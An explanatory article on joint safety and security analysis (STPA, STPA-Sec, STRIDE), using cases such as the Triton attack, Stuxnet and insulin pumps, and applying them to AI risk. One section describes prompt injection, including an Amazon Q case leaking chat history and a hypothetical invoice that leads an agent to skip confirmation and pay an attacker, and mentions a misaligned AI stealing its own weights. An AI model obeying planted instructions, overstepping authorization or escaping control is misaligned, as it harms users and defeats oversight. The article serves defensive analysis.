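# Joint safety and security analysis as a template for AI threat modeling

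## What separates safety from security, and why analyze them together?

Joint safety and security analysis, or co-analysis, means looking for accidental and deliberate causes of harm in the same system, either in one analysis or in two that exchange results. Engineers developed it for machines whose failure can kill people, such as aircraft, cars and chemical plants, once those machines came to depend on software and networks that outsiders could reach. Its best-known methods include System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts find hazards by working out how each command in a system could be unsafe, and a security extension, STPA-Sec. Researchers have begun to apply such methods to AI systems, where an accident, a hostile person and the system's own behavior can all contribute to one harmful event.

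In engineering, safety means protection against accidental harm and security means protection against deliberate harm. A car's brake failure is a safety problem if a seal wore out and a security problem if someone cut the line, though both can cause the same crash. The distinction is whether someone intended the harm. In a chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020), the risk researchers Blokland and Reniers define safety as a condition in which negative effects on people's objectives are unlikely, and they add the word "intentional" to define security.

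*Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety protects the environment from the system, and security protects the system from the environment. Classifying by intent instead usually gives the same result, but not always. A flood that ruins a control room is a security problem by direction but a safety problem by intent, because nobody caused it deliberately. A driver who deliberately steers a working car into a crowd creates a safety problem by direction but a security problem by intent. Intent is the more common test, and most AI risk schemes have adopted it.

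Some languages do not distinguish safety from security. Chinese uses *anquan* for both, which is why *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes separate terms for Chinese engineers. It also notes that, whatever terms are used, a security event can turn into a safety accident, and a safety feature such as an emergency maintenance password can give an attacker a way in.

### Losses, hazards, threats and vulnerabilities

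Suppose a disgruntled employee wants a storage tank at a chemical plant to overflow. A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for the system find unacceptable. Here it is a fire that kills workers, but it can also be pollution, a failed mission or a ruined reputation. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions, such as liquid above the tank's safe level when there is a spark nearby. A threat is a deliberate act that someone might carry out, in this case the employee making the tank overflow. A vulnerability is a weakness that leaves the system open to that act, such as an unlocked instrument cabinet.

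The same hazard can arise without a threat, for example if a level sensor sticks. In a chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's collection, Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, defines safety as freedom from losses whatever their cause, which makes security a part of safety. She also treats "hazard" and "vulnerability" as basically the same idea, though security specialists tend to use "vulnerability" more narrowly, for a specific flaw that someone can exploit.

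Leveson also restricts hazards to conditions that a system's designers or operators can control. For an aircraft, the hazard is flying too close to a mountain, not the mountain itself, which no designer can remove. The plant's engineers likewise cannot always prevent employees from becoming disgruntled, but a disgruntled employee, unlike a mountain, can watch what the engineers do and try something else.

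### Why two professions grew up

Safety engineers study how often a part fails and what happens when it does. They can rely largely on failure rates for similar components and on the accident investigations that the industry publishes. Security analysts study what an opponent could make the system do, and past records are less useful for that. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) gives the example of a failure that might happen by chance one time in a million, but that an attacker who controls the route to it can trigger every time. Security analysts therefore tend to focus on the worst case, while safety engineers tend to focus on probabilities.

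This difference explains the two fields' habits. Safety engineers share what went wrong, but software vendors often keep a flaw secret until they have a fix, because publishing it sooner would help attackers. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, add that accidents are usually obvious at once, whereas a break-in can continue unseen. They say security law therefore puts much of its emphasis on detection and forensics, while safety law stresses prevention.

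Institutions reinforced the division between safety and security. In aviation, one set of rules covers the condition and operation of aircraft, and another covers passenger screening and cockpit doors. Governments negotiated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, and Qi and colleagues note that the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries, since sharing security techniques could expose its own weaknesses. Having safety rules also did not guarantee that security would be addressed. The US Food and Drug Administration already had risk rules for medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure manufacturers also considered cybersecurity.

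For a long time this did little harm, because the machines were hard to reach. An engineer could trace the wires through a panel of relays and see what would make a valve open. Digital controllers then replaced the relays, and networks later connected the controllers to offices and suppliers. *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019) lists the assumptions behind traditional safety calculations: the system stays materially the same over time, its components fail independently and at random, and its operators are honest. An intruder on the network can violate all three by changing the program, making several components fail together, and sending false commands under an operator's name. According to Netkachova and Bloomfield, the "air gap" that plant owners used to say isolated their safety systems from the outside world often does not exist.

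### The Triton attack

A 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia tested these assumptions. Like most such plants, it had a safety instrumented system, a set of controllers that can halt the process when conditions become dangerous. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) reconstruct the attack in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*. The attackers were in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. From there they crossed into the plant's operational network, gave their program the name of a legitimate tool for reading the safety system's logs, and used a previously unknown flaw to rewrite the controllers' firmware in memory. The company had made this easier by not properly separating the safety network from the rest and by leaving the controllers open to reprogramming.

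The malware, which researchers named Triton, gave the attackers remote control of the equipment meant to stop a disaster. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, a 2022 press release, summarizes an indictment of one alleged attacker, a programmer at a Russian state research institute. The indictment alleges that the conspirators meant the plant to run unsafely while appearing to run normally. Nobody has proved that charge in court, but researchers have reproduced the malware's capabilities in test environments.

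The attack failed because of bugs in the attackers' malware. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the bugs caused an anomaly, several controllers detected it, and the plant went into a safe state. The FBI dates the attacks to June and August 2017, and there were two emergency shutdowns, according to the indictment. Afterwards the attackers broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

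The team supporting the safety system did not at first recognize an attack. They treated the misbehaving safety device as faulty, and the company called in cybersecurity specialists only after repeated failures. This matters for joint analysis because intent decides which profession handles a problem, and nobody at the site knew whether the failures were intentional.

Disabling a plant's shutdown system does not by itself kill anyone. The FBI describes the danger as arising if the plant were to enter an unsafe state while the attackers held the controllers. The attackers might have caused that state themselves, or a stuck valve might have caused it months later. In the second case, an attack and an ordinary accident would have combined to cause the disaster, and an analysis of either one alone would have looked reassuring. A safety engineer would have counted on the shutdown system to catch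 the stuck valve, and a security analyst guarding data might have given low priority to a controller that stores nothing worth stealing.

### Three ways to arrange the work

*An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) distinguishes three arrangements. In a unified analysis, one team analyzes accidental and deliberate causes using one method and one model of the system. In linked analyses, safety and security specialists keep their own methods but meet at fixed points to exchange findings. Both of these count as co-analysis. In the third arrangement, which does not, the specialists never exchange findings or do so too late to make much difference.

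The third, traditional arrangement is the hardest to defend. Conflicts between safety and security surface late, when changing a design is expensive, and the safety argument rests on the unstated assumption that nobody will tamper with the equipment. At the Saudi plant, a linked analysis would have needed just one exchange. The safety team would have told the security team which controllers must work for the plant to survive an upset, and the security team would have told them that those controllers were reachable from the office network.

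A unified analysis should find the same thing without the meeting, but it requires more from its participants. Johnson and Kelly reported in 2019 that no unified method had been widely adopted. Security teams were often too small to attend every session, and few people in either field knew the other well enough to make its judgments. Johnson and Kelly prefer linked analyses, but whether the fields should merge is still disputed.

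### Misuse, misalignment and mistakes

AI developers inherited both the old division and its vocabulary. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) starts from the usual distinction between unintentional and intentional harm. Research funding has followed the same line. For example, a US National Science Foundation program on safe learning systems expressly excluded work on defending them against adversaries. Qi and colleagues show how much the two outlooks can differ on a single event. When a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb (a "jailbreak"), someone thinking about safety may be unconcerned because the instructions are too naive to work. Someone thinking about security would call it a failure whether or not the instructions work, because the guardrail was supposed to hold and did not.

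Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit scheme for advanced AI. It sorts risks largely by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, a user deliberately has the system cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realizing it, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organizations and systems, where no single one is at fault.

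A misaligned AI system is a new kind of threat because it is a part of the machine that works against its owners. A worn seal has no aims, and a saboteur who cuts a brake line is a person. Blokland and Reniers suggest that a safety issue becomes a security issue when the objectives of two parties conflict. By that test, a misaligned system is a security problem even if every human involved means well. Shah and colleagues go some way toward this view. In their second line of defense, they treat the AI as an untrusted insider and borrow access control and monitoring from computer security.

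Sorting by intent helps analysts choose defenses, because each kind of bad actor calls for different ones. Keeping a dangerous capability away from criminals requires different work from training a model to behave well, and the two goals can conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. But sorting by intent requires an analyst to decide what an AI system "knew", a word Shah and colleagues use broadly enough to include an instinctive bias that the model learned in training. Intent can be hard to establish even when the intruders are human, as they were at the Saudi plant, where it took specialists to determine that there was any intent at all.

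The difficulty grows with AI agents. These are programs built around an AI model that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages, and that choose many of the steps themselves. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as though they came from its user. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which an injection could make Q, Amazon's assistant for businesses, produce malicious links. Clicking one would send the user's chat history to the attacker's server.

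A mixed pathway is a route to harm that combines at least two causes from this list: human misuse (by a user or an outsider), an agent's own choice, and an accident. For example, an outsider hides text in an invoice instructing any AI agent that reads it to pay a new account. The agent skips a confirmation step without authorization, and the payment goes through because an administrator forgot to restore a spending limit after a test.

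Shah and colleagues expect such mixtures. They say their risk areas overlap, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). They advise developers to combine the defenses from each area, but leave defenses designed for the combinations to future work. They also set mistakes aside because they think ordinary safety engineering can keep severe harm from them very unlikely. That argument is reasonable for mistakes that occur alone. The forgotten spending limit would have done no damage by itself, and neither would a stuck valve in a plant whose shutdown system worked.

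An analyst could instead start with the loss (money gone to a thief) and the hazard (the agent can make a large payment that nobody has checked), and only then ask what might cause the hazard. Leveson and her colleague William Young have argued that security analysis should work in this order. The systems they have in mind include people, who can choose to skip a step. In her chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's collection, Leveson examines the commands of an aircraft's flight crew in the same way as those of its automatic brake controller. Can an analysis that does not begin from intent also cover pathways that involve an outsider, an agent and an accident together?

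## How does STPA find hazards in a control structure?

STPA is based on a theory of accidents that Leveson calls STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this theory, a system is safe as long as something keeps its behavior within certain limits, and losses come from inadequate control. Control can be inadequate because a part breaks, or because of the design even when every part works. An analyst using STPA can therefore start from a loss before deciding who or what might cause it.

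The usual example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe that crashed in 1999. The method's main manual, the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), describes the case. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensitive sensors in the legs signaled touchdown. But vibration from unfolding the legs during the descent also set off the sensors. Engineers knew about this effect, but the software requirements didn't include it. The software shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface, and the probe fell the rest of the way. The vibration was within the design limits, and the computer followed its specification (Thomas, 2025, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*).

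Older methods treat an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. In *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, Leveson gives the example of a DC-10 airliner. Its cargo door failed, the cabin floor collapsed, the hydraulics failed, and the plane crashed. Engineers could break this chain with a stronger door. In fault tree analysis, they work backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could produce it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they ask how each component could fail and what would happen next.

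Both methods suit machines made of valves and relays, whose parts mostly fail by wearing out. An engineer could add "software stops engines too early" to a fault tree for the lander, but searching for failed parts would not prompt the engineer to think of it. According to Thomas, the lander's safety assessment relied on methods like these and did not identify the missing requirement. Leveson makes the general point in *An STPA Primer* (2013) that software can be perfectly reliable and still unsafe if its requirements specify unsafe behavior.

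### Losses, hazards and the worst case

The handbook divides STPA into four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and then write loss scenarios that explain how those actions or the hazards could occur.

An insulin pump is simple enough to illustrate all four. People with type 1 diabetes lack insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and an automated pump delivers it based on readings from a glucose sensor. Two published papers analyze such pumps. *Electromagnetic Hazard Analysis Technique based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, by Gonzalez-Atienza, Vanoost and colleagues, looks for harm from radio interference. *Abstract State Machines and System Theoretic Process Analysis for Safety-Critical Systems*, by Al-Shareefi, Lisitsa and Dixon, looks for errors in a pump's specification.

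In step one, the main losses are injury or death from blood glucose that is too low, which can cause confusion and convulsions, or too high, which can cause a coma. The hazards are that the pump delivers more insulin than the wearer needs (H-1) or less (H-2). *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) also lists overdosing and underdosing of insulin as main hazards of automated systems. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, for example that the pump must not deliver more insulin than the wearer needs. Sensor failure is only one possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on the list. Naming a component this early would narrow the search.

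The definition of a hazard includes "worst-case environmental conditions," so overdelivery of insulin is a hazard even if most extra doses turn out to be harmless. An extra dose may do no harm if the wearer is about to eat lunch, but it could kill someone who has just gone to sleep.

By the same reasoning, an analyst may not drop an unsafe command from the list even if an alarm would probably wake the wearer, since in the worst case the alarm is broken too. The attackers at the Saudi petrochemical plant had taken control of the safety equipment that a more optimistic analyst would have relied on.

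Almost any state could count as a hazard under worst-case reasoning, so the handbook limits hazards to states that designers never want. A flying aircraft can crash, but being in flight is not a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly. Similarly, with an insulin pump, insulin in the body is not a hazard, but too much insulin is.

### The pump as a control structure

In step two, analysts draw the control structure, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The wearer is at the top and can switch the pump on or off, choose automatic or manual mode, and order a dose by hand. The pump's controller, a small computer, is below the wearer. It commands a motor that pushes a syringe plunger to deliver insulin into the body. A sensor sends glucose readings to the controller, which displays them to the wearer and sounds an alarm if something is wrong.

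The wearer is also a controller, like an aircraft's flight crew. An arrow from the wearer to the pump means only that the wearer has a way to give the pump commands. Analysts do not assume that the recipient of a command will carry it out.

Drawing the diagram can expose a flaw early in the analysis. In this structure, the controller tracks how much insulin it has ordered but receives no measurement of how much has left the syringe. Gonzalez-Atienza and colleagues suggest adding a signal for the dose the syringe actually injects.

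### Testing one command

In step three, analysts ask when each command would be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action, shown here for the controller's command to deliver insulin.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The controller does not command insulin when the wearer's glucose is high and rising. | H-2 |
| Given wrongly | The controller commands insulin when the wearer's glucose is already low. | H-1 |
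| Mistimed | The controller commands a mealtime dose so late that glucose is already falling when the insulin takes effect. | H-2, then H-1 |
| Wrong duration | The controller keeps the motor running after it has delivered the full dose. | H-1 |

Every row must include the circumstances, because delivering insulin is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. These must be the actual circumstances, not what the controller registers. "The controller commands insulin when it wrongly registers high glucose" would be a mistake because it includes a cause of the unsafe command, and analysts look for causes in step four. Analysts can then turn each row into a constraint on the controller. The second row, for instance, becomes "the controller must not command insulin when the wearer's glucose is already low".

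Al-Shareefi and colleagues carried out this step more mechanically for the command that sounds the pump's warning alarm. They listed seven variables that the controller tracks, including the latest glucose reading and the insulin left in the reservoir. For each relevant combination of values, an expert judged whether it would be hazardous to sound the alarm, to sound it too early or too late, or not to sound it.

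The answers reduced to one rule. The alarm must sound at the next step if and only if glucose is below the safe minimum, the next dose would exceed the daily maximum, or the remaining insulin is no more than four maximum single doses.

The researchers then used a program to check this rule against a formal pump model based on an existing specification. The check failed because the model gave no alarm with 16 units of insulin left, which is exactly four maximum doses of four units. A similar check on another command showed that the pump could accept a manual order for five units when it had only four left. Both errors were in the specification, so even a pump in perfect condition would have had them.

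### Process models and loss scenarios

In step four, analysts search for causes, and much of that search concerns the process model, which is a controller's representation of the state of the thing it controls. The pump's process model includes the wearer's current glucose, the insulin delivered so far that day and the amount remaining. The controller bases its commands on this model because it has no other information about the wearer's body. If the model is wrong, the controller can issue unsafe commands even when its program is correct and its hardware is sound.

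In the first loss scenario for the pump, the wearer is asleep with low glucose, but the sensor reports a high level. Working as its programmers intended, the controller updates its process model with the false value, calculates the dose for someone with high glucose, and commands the motor to deliver it. The wearer's glucose falls further, causing convulsions.

Sensors do fail like this. epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024) reports that, after two injuries, Abbott recalled some glucose sensors that could read too high. Falsely low readings are also dangerous. An FDA alert (2025) warned that certain Abbott sensors could lead people to eat too much carbohydrate, or to delay or skip their insulin. In that case, the controller with the wrong process model is a person. By mid-November 2025, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven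 deaths associated with the problem. Serious injuries had risen to 860 by January 7, 2026, with no further deaths, according to FOX 13 News' *FDA* (2026).

According to the handbook, a process model can also go wrong without a false reading, because the controller misreads or ignores correct information, the information arrives late or never, or the designers never provided it. The handbook illustrates the last case with a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software did not reproduce the movement. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Adding the missing feedback to the software was a better solution than strengthening the pedals, which would not have addressed the cause.

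In the pump's second loss scenario, the controller issues no unsafe command. It calculates the right dose and sends the motor a series of electrical pulses, each of which turns it one step. A mobile phone next to the pump induces extra pulses in the circuit, so the motor runs too fast and delivers too much insulin. Gonzalez-Atienza and colleagues cite a similar incident with a hospital infusion pump in 2006. A patient's phone rang, and within a minute a nurse noticed that the pump was showing a rate of 120 milliliters an hour instead of the prescribed 20. The patient was not harmed.

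The two scenarios lead to different constraints. For the false reading, the controller must reject any value that implies a faster change than blood glucose can undergo, and must limit how much insulin it orders over a given period. The limit would help regardless of what made the reading false, even if it was a deliberate attack. It would not help in the phone scenario, because the extra pulses enter the system after the controller has given its command. That scenario requires the missing measurement at the syringe. The controller must compare the insulin delivered with the insulin ordered, and must stop the motor and sound the alarm if they differ.

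Analysts have had more trouble with step four than with step three, where the four types tell them what to look for. Users told Thomas that writing scenarios felt "ad-hoc" by comparison. He has since developed a version that sorts scenarios by where the control loop goes wrong:

- The controller has correct information but gives an unsafe command.
- The controller has wrong or missing information.
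- The controller's command is safe, but it does not reach the process properly.
- The command arrives properly, but the process responds unsafely.

For the Mars lander, the first class leads analysts to ask why the computer would shut down the engines when its inputs correctly show that the craft is still in the air. One answer is that the software has no requirement forbidding it, as was the case on the real lander. Thomas reports that the new procedure often catches unknown flaws, but that its extra rules take longer to teach.

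### How much work it takes

The lists of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios grow quickly. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) consider a small system with five components and 20 control actions. If each control action can be unsafe in all four ways, there are 80 unsafe control actions. If each of those has four kinds of loss scenario, there are 320 scenarios. The actual counts can be higher or lower, because one type can produce several unsafe control actions or none. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o draft both lists for an engineer to review.

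STPA is often less daunting in practice than the figures make it look. Analysts can start with an abstract control structure, such as one that treats a whole flight crew as one controller, and add detail only where they need it. Leveson describes an early analysis of the US missile defense system that took two people five months, though neither knew the system beforehand. They found so many ways to launch an interceptor by accident that deployment was delayed by six months. Hospital work can take longer. In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, a team of seven began before the hospital had treated anyone with the new machine and continued through its first year of treatments.

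### What STPA leaves open

Writing 320 scenarios does not show how likely any of them is. Leveson says the aim is to design a safe and secure system, not to predict the likelihood of a loss. She and Thomas argue that failure probabilities make sense for parts that fail at random, and that software and people do not fail that way. Their handbook gives the example of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

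That is a good reason to distrust such numbers, but it does not help a team decide what to fix first. Analysts trace every scenario to a loss, so they can rank scenarios by the severity of the loss. A very rare route to a death would then rank the same as a common one.

STPA also does not prove that an analysis is complete. The handbook calls only the list of four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". Analysts can still omit a hazard, leave a controller out of the diagram or fail to think of a cause. Control structures usually do not show physical effects, such as fire spreading, or which devices are close together. This makes the phone beside the pump easy to miss, and Gonzalez-Atienza and colleagues added a step to STPA for listing nearby sources of interference.

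Two STPA teams may also reach different results. Hulme and Stanton's *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* compared the work of 30 expert analysts using three methods, including CAST, the STAMP method for investigating past accidents. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three methods, although different analysts agreed significantly more when using CAST. STPA teams have to imagine an accident instead of investigating one, so there is little reason to expect them to agree more closely.

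Published analyses do not always follow the handbook. Gonzalez-Atienza and colleagues list a false sensor reading as an unsafe control action, but under the handbook's rules it is a cause of one. They also correctly say in one place that a falsely high reading makes the pump deliver more insulin, but say in another that the pump delivers less. Carefully linking losses, hazards and scenarios does not prevent this kind of error.

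No formal standard specified what an STPA had to contain until March 2025, when the engineering body SAE International issued J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). Mark Vernacchia, a former General Motors engineer, chaired the task force that developed it. He writes in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) that practitioners from more than 47 companies worked on it over five years.

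J3307 specifies the objectives, activities and required documents for every part of the four steps, and a companion document, J3187, explains how to do the work. It also covers systems with no physical process to control, and SAE gives the example of Google Maps, where the "controlled process" is a virtual map. A customer can now require J3307 in a contract and check that a supplier has delivered every document, but it still takes someone who knows the real system to check that the control structure matches it.

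## How does STPA-Sec bring attackers into the analysis?

STPA-Sec keeps the four steps of STPA and adds attackers only in the last one, when analysts write loss scenarios. Young and Leveson (2013) proposed it in *Systems thinking for safety and security* as a way for security specialists, operators and system experts to work out together how a system could enter a vulnerable state. They think it is a mistake to start with the attackers and what they might try, as security analysts more often do.

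### The case for starting with losses

Security analysts borrow much of their language from the military and picture a battle between adversaries and defenders, with layers of defenses in between. After a theft of customer data, investigators trace the thief's steps and usually find a missing barrier that would have stopped the theft. They then treat the attack as the cause of the loss and conclude that the barrier should have been in place.

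To put barriers in the right places, defenders who work this way have to guess correctly who will attack, what the attackers want and which route they will take. The list of possible threats is very long, and a defense built for the wrong one may not work. Preparing for the most sophisticated attackers may not stop less skilled ones, since a simple error in a requirement or an operating procedure can let an amateur in.

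Defenders have much more control over their own system than over its attackers. They may never learn whether anyone intended a given loss, but they can decide in advance which losses are unacceptable and which system states would lead to them. Young and Leveson therefore want analysts to ask first what let the system enter a vulnerable state, and only later who might exploit it. Removing one vulnerability can defeat several threats at once, including some nobody predicted, such as a dishonest employee. The list of losses is also short, and analysts can trace every later entry back to it, so reviewers can spot gaps more easily. Young and Leveson accept that nobody can prove such a list complete.

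Under STPA-Sec, analysts should still consider an attacker's intent, but only after they understand the system well enough to see what an attacker could achieve. Ordinary security work, such as guarding networks, should continue. The approach changes the order of the work and where most of the effort should go.

Leveson's 2020 chapter goes further. Her definition of safety already covers deliberate losses, and she writes that intent is not very important for preventing losses and is irrelevant when the consequences are the same. This claim about intent is harder to defend, because two causes with the same consequence may still need different remedies.

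### One extra question in step four

Leveson demonstrates the method on an aircraft's wheel brakes. Pilots are busy at touchdown, so they can arm an automatic controller to apply the brakes for them. One hazard is that the aircraft slows too little after landing. One unsafe control action is that the armed controller does not command braking while the aircraft is rolling down the runway. So far, the analysis is the same for safety and security.

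In step four, analysts ask why the controller would not command braking. Its process model may show the aircraft as still in the air, which can happen if water on the runway makes the wheels skid instead of turning, a sensor fails, or a crosswind landing produces conflicting signals about whether the aircraft is on the ground.

The analysts then ask how an adversary could inject, fake, alter, intercept or read the information the controller uses. Leveson adds four causes: an attacker could send a false signal that the wheels are turning too slowly, flood the system so the true reading arrives late, block the reading, or cut the power to the sensors.

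An attacker can also interfere after the controller has given the right command, as the mobile phone did with the insulin pump. In one of Leveson's scenarios, the controller orders braking but the brakes don't respond because they are in an alternate mode that bypasses the controller. An earlier command may have put them in that mode for ordinary reasons, or an attacker may have injected that earlier command.

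All these attacks lead to an unsafe control action or a hazard the team had already listed, so adding them takes little work. But the team could easily overlook an attack that leads to none of the listed hazards.

### Stuxnet and the false speed reading

Young and Leveson's best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. The loss was the damage, and the hazard was that the centrifuges spun too fast. The unsafe control action was a command to increase speed when the centrifuges were already at maximum speed. In their account, the controller gave this command because its process model showed a lower speed than the real one.

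A broken sensor could have produced the same false reading, and the controller would have responded with the same command. Leveson concludes that the most effective protection is also the same in both cases. She suggests a mechanical limiter that prevents the centrifuges from spinning too fast, or an analog gauge that shows their speed, either of which an engineer could have installed without anticipating a worm.

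In the real attack, Stuxnet altered the program on the controllers and itself changed the centrifuges' speed, while replaying normal readings to the operators. A mechanical limiter would still have helped, but a limit in the controller's software might not have, because the attackers had changed that software. Similarly, the insulin pump's software limit on doses would not stop someone who can rewrite the pump's program.

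Adding a second sensor raises a similar difficulty. This works well if sensors fail independently, but an attacker who can fake one reading may be able to fake two. Analysts who notice only that sensor failure and faked readings lead to the same command could choose a remedy that works for just one of them. They have to list the deliberate causes and check each remedy against them, considering that an attacker may look for a way around it.

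### Help with thinking of attacks

Leveson's extra question is useful only if someone on the team can answer it. According to *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, 2021), Schmittner, Ma and Puschner applied STPA-Sec to a hybrid vehicle's battery management system and reported in 2016 that it gave too little guidance on deliberate causes. They added prompts to step four, such as "tampered feedback" and deliberate congestion of the feedback path. With these prompts, they identified high-level attack scenarios better than before.

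Other researchers borrowed STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft that security analysts already used. It is named after six kinds of threat. The table applies them to the insulin pump, assuming that the pump communicates by radio with its glucose sensor and a phone app. Hazard H-1 is too much insulin, and H-2 is too little.

| STRIDE category | Example for the pump | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger's transmitter poses as the glucose sensor. | H-1 or H-2 |
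| Tampering | Someone changes a real reading on its way to the controller. | H-1 or H-2 |
| Repudiation | Someone who ordered a dose denies it, and the pump has no record. | None directly |
| Information disclosure | An eavesdropper copies the wearer's glucose readings. | None |
| Denial of service | Someone jams the radio so that no readings arrive. | H-1 or H-2 |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone uses an app that should only display data to order insulin. | H-1 |

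de Souza, César and colleagues (2020), in *Extending STPA with STRIDE to identify cybersecurity loss scenarios*, added this checklist to STPA's search for loss scenarios. They tried the combination on one example and found that it made the analysis more complete while the system was still a concept. Researchers still use it. Carniel, Bezerra and Hirata, in *Workflow for Conflict and Reinforcement Identification Based on STPA and STRIDE* (2025), used plain STPA to find the safety requirements for a drone delivery system and STPA with STRIDE to find its cybersecurity requirements.

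An analyst working from the six categories may know that tampering is possible without knowing how anyone would do it. In *A STAMP-based ontology approach to support safety and security analyses*, Pereira, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) built a library of attacks and countermeasures from earlier analyses. Their program links each attack to the kinds of scenario it could cause, so engineers who are not security specialists can look up what might apply. In a preliminary test on an aeronautical system, engineers found more attack scenarios with the library than with STPA-Sec alone. They also dealt with some unsafe control actions that they would otherwise have missed.

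Using a library of known attacks brings back some of the reliance on knowledge of attackers that Young and Leveson wanted to reduce. The effect is limited because analysts consult the library only after they have listed the losses, hazards and unsafe control actions. If the library lacks a new kind of attack, the hazard that the attack would cause may still be on the list.

### A separate step for adversaries

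In the doctoral thesis *A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety* (2019), Giles Howard describes trying two ways of including attackers before settling on a third. The first version of the method stayed close to STPA and STPA-Sec, and it did poorly at finding security problems that had no effect on safety. In the second, analysts considered attacks while they searched for the causes of unsafe control actions, much as in STPA-Sec. This overloaded the step, because they had to examine the remaining safety problems and nearly all the security problems at the same time.

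The final version, SE-STPA (Security-Enhanced STPA), has a separate step for adversaries after the analysis of control actions and before the search for causes. In this step, analysts mark the points in the control structure where someone could interfere, describe each likely adversary, work out what that adversary could do, and write requirements to prevent it.

Howard used this approach in two case studies. For a smart electricity meter, the adversaries were a customer committing fraud and an insider. For a group of drones, they were nation-states, activists, curious individuals and "unintentional adversaries". The last category implies that an adversary does not have to intend harm.

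SE-STPA also addresses a weakness of STPA unrelated to attackers. Analysts using STPA write constraints, but STPA includes no check that those constraints prevent the hazards or are compatible with one another. Howard has analysts express the requirements in Event-B, a mathematical language for describing how a system may behave, and use software to check them. Because the adversary step comes before this check, the check covers requirements against attacks as well as those against accidents. However, someone on the team has to know Event-B, and Howard found complex requirements hard to express in it.

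### From the diagram to the network

A control structure shows who gives commands to whom, but not how the commands travel. The arrow from the glucose sensor to the pump's controller could stand for a wire inside the case or a radio signal that a stranger across the room can pick up. Yu makes this objection using the example of a water cooling system. Analysts using STPA-Sec ask when the command "increase the water flow" would be dangerous, but in Yu's view they do not consider the channel that carries it.

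Yu overstates the gap. In Leveson's braking example, one attacker blocks a signal and another injects a command, and both attack the channel. Still, an engineer can't tell which cable, radio or program needs protection just from knowing that an attacker could block the signal.

Friedberg and colleagues addressed this in 2017 with STPA-SafeSec. As Yu describes it, they combined STPA and STPA-Sec in one method, added security constraints, and had analysts match the abstract control structure to the system's real components. For the pump, an analyst would replace the arrow from the sensor with the sensor's transmitter, the radio link, the pump's receiver and the software that decodes the signal. Each can have its own weaknesses. The analyst can also start with a flaw in the receiver and trace which readings pass through it and which doses depend on those readings. An engineer who hears of a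 new flaw can then judge whether it could harm the wearer.

Howard objects that some of the security techniques in STPA-SafeSec require a finished design or even a working system, whereas analysts can begin STPA with little more than a statement of what the system is for. That is a good reason not to rely on STPA-SafeSec alone. A team could still begin with an abstract analysis and match it to components as engineers choose them, since STPA analysts add detail in stages anyway.

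SAFE and Secure, a method by Procter and colleagues that Howard also reviews, focuses on components in a different way and leaves intent almost entirely out of the analysis. Analysts take one component at a time and classify all the inputs that could make it misbehave, without needing to know whether an input is wrong by accident or because someone altered it. They choose measures that keep bad inputs out, such as encryption or data checks, then look for faults inside the component before moving to the next.

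### Leaks that endanger nobody

The STRIDE table listed no hazard for information disclosure because an eavesdropper who copies the wearer's glucose readings does not change the dose. Yu gives a similar example from cars that receive software updates. The main control actions are a request and a response, so analysts ask what would happen if the car accepted a false request or dropped a valid response. Someone who secretly copies the data in transit causes neither, so the analysts may not notice the leak.

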